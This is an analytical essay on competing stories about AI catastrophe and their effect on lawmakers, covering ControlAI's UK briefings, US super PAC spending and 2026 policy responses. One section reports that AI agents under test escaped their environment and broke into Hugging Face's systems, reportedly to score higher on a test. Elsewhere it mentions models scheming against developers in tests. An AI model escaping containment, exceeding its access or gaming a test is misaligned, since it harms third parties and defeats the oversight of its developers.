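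Some supporters of AI safety have claimed too much for this study. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. There are several reasons for caution:

- A person can rate every harm 10 out of 10, but a committee can't hold two hearings in the same hour. The original complaint is about limited time and money more than about concern.
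- The participants were members of the public answering soon after they read a few headlines. A legislator may hear about extinction for months.
- The headlines had small effects even on beliefs about existential risk, so they may have been too weak to distract anyone.

Government actions in 2023 provide evidence for both sides. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four sessions on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. We don't know what officials would have discussed in either case if nobody had mentioned extinction.

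García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes led some British parliamentarians to doubt whether existing laws were adequate and to seek a deeper understanding of AI. She is a campaigner describing her own meetings, but her account suggests that concern about a present harm can lead politicians to consider future ones.

*Big bang, low bar* objects to the *Nature* editorial on different grounds. If a possible harm is big enough, even a low probability justifies taking it seriously, so calling the harm hypothetical isn't enough reason to dismiss it. Critics could reply that this reasoning would justify attention to any disaster someone can imagine. People who warn of a disaster still need some evidence that its probability is more than negligible.

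### Cures that arrive too late

Andreessen made the most extreme version of this argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder", which makes anyone who wants regulation the villain. His firm invests in AI companies, which gives him a reason to oppose rules that might slow them.

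Amodei makes a gentler case. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he describes how his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His father's death gives the argument an identifiable victim and shows that a few years can matter enormously to a patient, but AI regulation didn't cause that delay. Amodei also tells the story in an essay that argues for slowing down, so one can believe in the cures without accepting Andreessen's conclusion.

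AI has already helped medical research. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is now a common tool in biology, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold is a specialised system that nobody fears will escape human control, and a ban on superintelligence needn't affect it. ControlAI's statement distinguishes specialised systems from superintelligence for this reason.

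Defenders of the story can reply that future cures may depend on general-purpose AI that can plan and carry out research, which a slowdown would affect. They may be right, but new drugs also must go through years of trials on patients. If the trials take most of the time, a six-month delay in AI could delay a cure by less than six months.

Whether delaying AI would save more lives than it loses depends on how many deaths the delay would cause and how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, both of which are uncertain. Suppose a year's delay would cause a million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 8,000 risk of extinction would also cause a million deaths on average, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than that. Many people who warn of catastrophe think the risk is far higher than 1 in 8,000, but that doesn't establish how much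 a year's delay would reduce it, and nobody has measured the reduction. If the delay made no difference to safety, a million people would die without any lives being saved.

### One break-in, several explanations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

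Accounts differ even about how many AI systems were to blame. The Next Web blamed OpenAI's "most advanced model", *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) described two models, and Amodei described a "swarm". These accounts can all be true, because one model can run many agents at once, but a swarm sounds more frightening than a faulty program.

People explained the break-in in four main ways:

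| Explanation | What went wrong | What would prevent another |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A test had an unforeseen result | Correcting the fault |
| Negligence | Companies ran dangerous tests without adequate barriers | Stricter rules and penalties for companies |
| Uncontrollable AI | Developers can't reliably stop their systems from pursuing a goal in harmful ways | Slowing down until they can |
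| Weak security | Computer systems weren't ready for attackers like these | Better defences |

Outlook India published something close to the accident version, in which an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face" behaved in ways its developers hadn't intended. There was no joint project. The mistake presents the victim as a partner and makes the break-in sound like an experiment that went wrong.

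Alberto mentions the negligence version, asking whether the year's hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". He considers the difference irrelevant to his point, but it matters a great deal to a legislator. Negligence has familiar remedies, such as inspections, fines and lawsuits. If even careful companies can't control their systems, those remedies may not be enough.

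The sponsors of the state laws favoured the third version. The New York State Assembly document calls the incidents a "warning shot" and says that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers can't keep models from "going rogue". Amodei compares the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. This language casts the agents as villains. The Next Web gives a simpler explanation, that the model was trying to score higher on an internal test. A system that pursues a test score by any available route can be very dangerous without hating anyone or wanting power.

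Some companies responded by working on security. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that Nvidia formed a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and others to develop tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. Treating the risk as a security problem suits CrowdStrike, which sells cybersecurity, but good defences would help whichever explanation is right. According to Gold, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels".

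The explanations are partly compatible. The agents attempted the break-in and the barriers failed, and under the accident investigators' rule both count as causes, because correcting either would have prevented the harm. Their supporters disagree mainly about whether barriers will keep working as AI improves. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Someone who favours the security explanation can answer that defenders will have more capable AI too.

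Amodei also rejects the idea that one company was to blame, citing milder incidents across the industry. Those incidents are good evidence that the failure wasn't unique to OpenAI, but they don't rule out negligence, since several companies under the same competitive pressure could all have cut corners.

People can fit the break-in into all five of the larger stories. Those who fear the company race can say that competition left too little time for safe testing. Those who suspect capture can say that the leading companies are using their own failure to justify rules that protect them, and Alberto reports that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. Those worried about China can argue that a hostile state's agents could do the same on purpose, so America needs the best AI for defence. Those who want faster cures can point out that the damage was small.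 The break-in is hardest to fit into the distraction story, because it had a real victim in the present and is also one of the main pieces of evidence for a future catastrophe.

An official could learn more by asking what happened after the repairs. If similar agents stay inside a properly built test environment, even when testers give them good reasons to leave, the accident and negligence explanations become more likely. If the agents keep escaping environments that independent experts had judged secure, it becomes harder to blame carelessness.

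## What lawmakers did after hearing these stories

Hardly anyone has recorded what officials thought about AI catastrophe before hearing a story about it, so it's difficult to tell what the story changed. ControlAI has come closest. Its staff in Britain counted the parliamentarians they met and noted which ones then signed a public statement.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

García Martínez gave 126 of her 140 introductory briefings to parliamentarians and the other 14 to staff alone. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% sat in the House of Lords, and 22% belonged to the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

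In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks. Some had a causal story of their own. One told her that if a company built a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it, because that is what boards are for.

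She begins her own story by showing parliamentarians a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and the list of scientists and company heads who signed it. She then explains that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they can't look inside a system to see why it acts as it does. She describes tests in which AI models schemed against their developers, and points out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft must prove them safe before anyone uses them. Finally, she asks the parliamentarians for their signatures.

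The sentence that contains the word "extinction" only reports what other people have said, so a parliamentarian could sign the statement while doubting that those people are right. The only claim signatories themselves make about the danger is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".

### From one in three to nearly one in two

Three figures for the campaign's success are in circulation:

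| Source | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| García Martínez, May 2025 | 1 in 3 | Lawmakers who backed the campaign after meeting ControlAI and hearing a clear request |
| Andrea, March 2026 | About 1 in 2 | British lawmakers who supported the campaign after a briefing |
| lgonza, May 2026 | About 48.5% | Politicians who didn't support the campaign before their meeting; the rate leaves out anyone who signed without one |

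Andrea (2026) reports ControlAI's own results. The last estimate comes from an outside assessment by lgonza and a co-author, but it isn't independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they got their data from ControlAI. They disclose the conflict of interest.

By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings. If each of 160 meetings was with a different politician who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% signing rate would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would then have signed without a meeting, or before theirs started. García Martínez's briefing would not have persuaded them, though they may have heard the same story from a colleague.

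The success rate also rose. One in three of the first 70 meetings would be about 23 signatures, which leaves 55 from the next 90, or about 61%. García Martínez's rule of thumb is to keep 80% of a pitch the same, so the rate may have nearly doubled while the story barely changed, and something else was probably helping. But the two rates may not measure quite the same thing, the other 20% of the pitch may have improved a lot, and some people who heard it in early 2025 may have signed a year later.

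lgonza also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and puts its speed at or near the top. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. However, only about half of ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster are MPs. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. lgonza also starts the clock in December 2024, whereas García Martínez says she began asking for signatures that September. In any case, a fast campaign may owe its speed to its staff, its timing or its request as much as to its story.

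### Other reasons to sign

Each of the rival explanations has some support in the campaign's own account, and ControlAI could test each one with a different comparison:

| Explanation | Sign of it | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic people accept meetings | Staff wrote to parliamentarians widely and met those who chose to engage | Survey people whom ControlAI has picked at random to brief later |
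| Expert authority | One parliamentarian noticed that even Bill Gates had signed the 2023 statement | Show the list of experts in only half of the briefings |
| Colleagues' signatures | Support grew faster after the first 40 to 50 signatures | Mention the existing supporters in only half |
| Constituents' emails | British subscribers sent more than 10,000 | Switch off the email tool in randomly chosen constituencies |
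| News events | Sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians want to learn more | Compare people already briefed with people still waiting in the same week |
| A mild request | The statement asks for regulation the government had promised | Ask half to sign a call for prohibition instead |

Constituents' emails look like the weakest of these. lgonza estimates that emails alone produced only 5 to 10 supporters, and almost half of the Westminster signatories are members of the House of Lords, who have no constituents.

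Colleagues' signatures look more important. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to win because they took the greatest risk, and that later ones found it easier to join once they saw colleagues they trusted taking part. That would explain the rising success rate better than a change in the story.

ControlAI couldn't test everything at once. With 70 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two sign-up rates would be about 16 percentage points, so a test could only just detect the difference between a third and a half of people signing up.

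The evidence of the campaign's influence is stronger for one piece of proposed law. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI, tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also require a report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. So a campaigner's story reached a legislative text, although Sobel may have favoured such powers before anyone briefed him. When lgonza wrote in May, the House of Commons hadn't yet considered the amendment.

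### Whether to lead with extinction

When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they all said that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, but they were wrong. García Martínez concludes that campaigners should ask how many people a piece of advice is based on, and should require much more evidence before dropping a central message than a minor one.

She also makes a moral argument for keeping the word: leading experts describe the risk this way, and a campaigner who softens the message for one audience will lose everyone's trust when people compare what they were told. A softer statement might attract more signatures, though nobody has tried the same campaign without the word, and her argument holds either way.

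There is more evidence against leading with extinction when the audience is the public. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, published a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. This result matters more for a movement that needs thousands of people to march or write letters than for a team of three that wants signatures from parliamentarians.

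The two sides are also closer than they seem. García Martínez opens by citing people who have said that AI poses an extinction risk. She advises against opening with the bare claim, because the listener will ask "How so?" and she lacks the authority to answer convincingly. When parliamentarians suspect company heads of exaggerating to attract investment, she replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars to do the same. As with Coxon's warning, these examples are better evidence that the speakers are sincere than that AI is dangerous.

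### Washington and Ottawa

ControlAI's American work is at an earlier stage. In about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee, it briefed 18 members of Congress and met staff from more than 90 congressional offices. The accounts give no sign-up rate. The audience also differed from the British one, because most of these conversations were with congressional staff, who then had to retell the story to the member.

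García Martínez quotes another advocate, who met with at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Their surprise shows that the offices hadn't known this, and perhaps that they were paying attention. Nobody reports whether any of the offices acted on it.

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI and others who share its concerns, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Andrea writes that ControlAI's work "led to" the hearings, and lgonza agrees, but both rely on the campaign's own knowledge. The witness list is consistent with their account, but also with a committee that had already decided to study the subject and sought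 out well-known critics. Settling the question would require finding out which member proposed the hearings and whether that member had shown any interest in the subject before meeting ControlAI.

### Lobbying and election money

The AI industry has mostly lobbied more senior officials than ControlAI has. lgonza reviewed British government disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. In the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others 8.7 to 1.

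The disclosures show that industry had far more chances to tell its side to the people who decide whether the government introduces a bill. But ministers have good reasons to meet companies that invest in the country. The disclosures also don't reveal what anyone said, so they can't show that ministers heard the foreign race story or the one about delayed cures, let alone believed them.

In the United States, the two camps also fought through super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. There were two main networks in the elections of November 2026:

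| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Well-known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which uses Public First's own figure for what the group spent. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 seats.

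Leading the Future's record looks much better than its rival's, but it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. A fund that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect 38 wins even if it changes no votes. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races. But most of the money in those races came from the crypto industry, including $64 million in Ohio.

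The race that attracted the most AI money was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters preferred the industry's story.

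In South Carolina, AI groups spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state Trump carried by 18 points.

The midterm results don't show that Andrews's story beat the industry's money. Two thirds of voters did tell an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the results in key races to opposition to data centres. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Republicans lost in many places where nobody was arguing about AI. Voters can also oppose a data centre without believing the AI catastrophe claim.

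### Separating the story from the money

Political spending can work by spreading a story, as when a super PAC pays for an advertisement. In Kansas, an AI group's advertisement for a candidate who later lost warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit". This story blames a rival, as Sanders's own stories about AI companies do.

Money can also influence lawmakers without a story. A critic quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* says the network wanted to scare lawmakers out of taking any stand on AI safety. If that worked, the effect would not appear in the election results, because it would be bills that nobody introduced. After Bores lost, a legislator could have dropped an AI bill while still thinking it was a good idea.

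Comparing retiring legislators with those seeking re-election could help separate the two explanations. Retiring legislators hear the same stories as their colleagues but have no next campaign for a super PAC to threaten. If sponsors of AI bills who were seeking re-election became quieter after June 2026 and those who were retiring didn't, money would be the more likely reason. The two groups would need to be otherwise similar, and there may be too few retiring sponsors for a firm answer.

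Spending on candidates didn't reliably win their agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, still wants federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", which is closer to the group's position, but the group may have supported him because he already held that view.

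A group that wants to prevent regulation also needs less from lawmakers than a group that wants to pass it, because it only has to stop a bill at one stage. NDTV Profit notes that even limited access can be enough to weaken a bill.

Some members of Congress have already decided what the election results mean. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who called the vote an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Senator Ed Markey, who promised AI executives many subpoenas. The lawmakers' interpretation could affect policy even if most voters were thinking about food prices.

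### Whether Congress follows the public

Politicians may also respond to public discussion between elections. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public Twitter posts that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about AI 22% more than usual, which amounts to one and a half extra posts a week from the whole of Congress. When members of Congress posted more, public posting was only 2% higher.

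Schiff also sorted the posts by frame:

| Frame | Increase in posts from Congress | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and the economy | 20% | No |
| Ethics | 13% | Yes |
| International competition | 4% | Yes |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress only in discussions of AI in general or its economic side. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion implies, because the difference between 20% and 13% could be chance. He also warns against reading the results as cause and effect, since the public and Congress may both have been reacting to the same news. People who post with #AI aren't typical voters either, and in those years hardly any of them would have been discussing superintelligence the way people did in 2026.

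The ethics frame grew from almost none of Congress's posts about AI to about half of them in three years, while among the public it rose only from around 5% to 8%. Members must have picked it up from someone other than the public, perhaps journalists, researchers or one another.

### How AI becomes a partisan issue

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues sent a survey about AI to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices answered, about 2%, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. Of respondents, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no clear difference between the parties, and large majorities of both parties were seriously concerned about social and ethical risks. They disagreed about methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation.

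The researchers also followed four cases in which states passed AI laws:

| Case | What happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | The sponsor dropped a requirement that the scores be free of bias and kept one for public access to the data | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021: AI in hiring | Employers first had to tell applicants about it, and later had to report applicants' race | Support from both parties, then some Republican opposition |
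| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Insurers opposed civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Six academics supported limits and only two witnesses opposed them | Some Republican support |

From these cases, Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it falls into. Legislators from both parties could accept that AI was a "black box" that needed opening, but they divided along existing party lines once the problem became racial discrimination.

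Idaho also provides a rare record of a particular story influencing legislators. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. According to the researchers, this interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill. The unanimous vote cannot be credited to the story alone, because the sponsor had also removed the bill's most contentious requirement. The bill also had a powerful backer in the American Bail Coalition, which helped to draft it and whose members lose business when courts release more defendants without bail.

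All four laws passed, so the study can't show how often partisanship stopped a bill. The laws also dealt with present harms and came before ChatGPT. The researchers think the chances of cooperation have fallen since then, as lobbyists have become better organised and proposals more demanding.

Polarisation reduces the number of undecided officials without anyone having to persuade them. A legislator who has never thought about AI can vote on it confidently once the party has a position. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 60 are inattentive to the issue. If both parties take clear and opposite positions, perhaps 45 of the 60 will follow their party. The other 15 may be cross-pressured, for instance because their party opposes regulation but their voters are afraid of AI. A story about how AI could escape human control would have reached all 60 a year earlier, before party loyalty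 could weaken its effect.

The American midterms may have made AI safety more partisan. Both super PAC networks have a separate arm for each party, but most of the Republicans they supported in close races lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First did better with Democrats. If safety advocates' new allies in Congress are nearly all Democrats, Republicans have one more reason to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

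García Martínez says party affects her meetings with British parliamentarians less than whether they have a background in computing or an interest in problems such as climate change. That may be because the main British parties haven't yet taken opposing positions on superintelligence.

### After the break-ins of 2026

American officials did a good deal after the Hugging Face break-in in July and Coxon's warning in September. The order of events makes it easy to assume that one led to the other, but the evidence for a link varies:

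| Official action | Evidence that a story or incident caused it |
|---|---|
| In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI | Strong: the inquiry is about the break-in |
| On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord | Only sequence: it followed the break-in, Coxon's warning and Amodei's essay within weeks |
| On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies | Weak: the investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in |
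| New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 | None for its passage: the state had finished the law by April |
| In December, Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence | Some: his speech cited recent disruptions, but he already wanted to regulate AI |

Senator Hawley's inquiry shows that the break-in got his attention, but not which of the competing explanations he accepts. A senator could investigate OpenAI because he thinks AI is uncontrollable or because he thinks the company was careless, and he would request the same documents in either case.

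The accord is harder to interpret. According to the Associated Press, it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators two weeks earlier, so his essay may have influenced the text. But any large company also offers auditors and board committees when it wants to reassure a government. Trump had rejected a slowdown, and the accord doesn't require one. The public record doesn't show whether he signed it because the warnings worried him, because they worried voters five weeks before an election, or because a voluntary promise might head off a law.

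The state legislators who called the incidents a "warning shot" had all supported regulation beforehand, and the break-in gave them a better argument for it.

By December, Congress had still not agreed on what an AI bill should contain. Democrats take control in January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future has pointed out, and the president can veto whatever passes. Anyone who wants a federal law will therefore have to win over some Republicans, including some who have just watched colleagues lose their seats to opponents who campaigned against AI companies.
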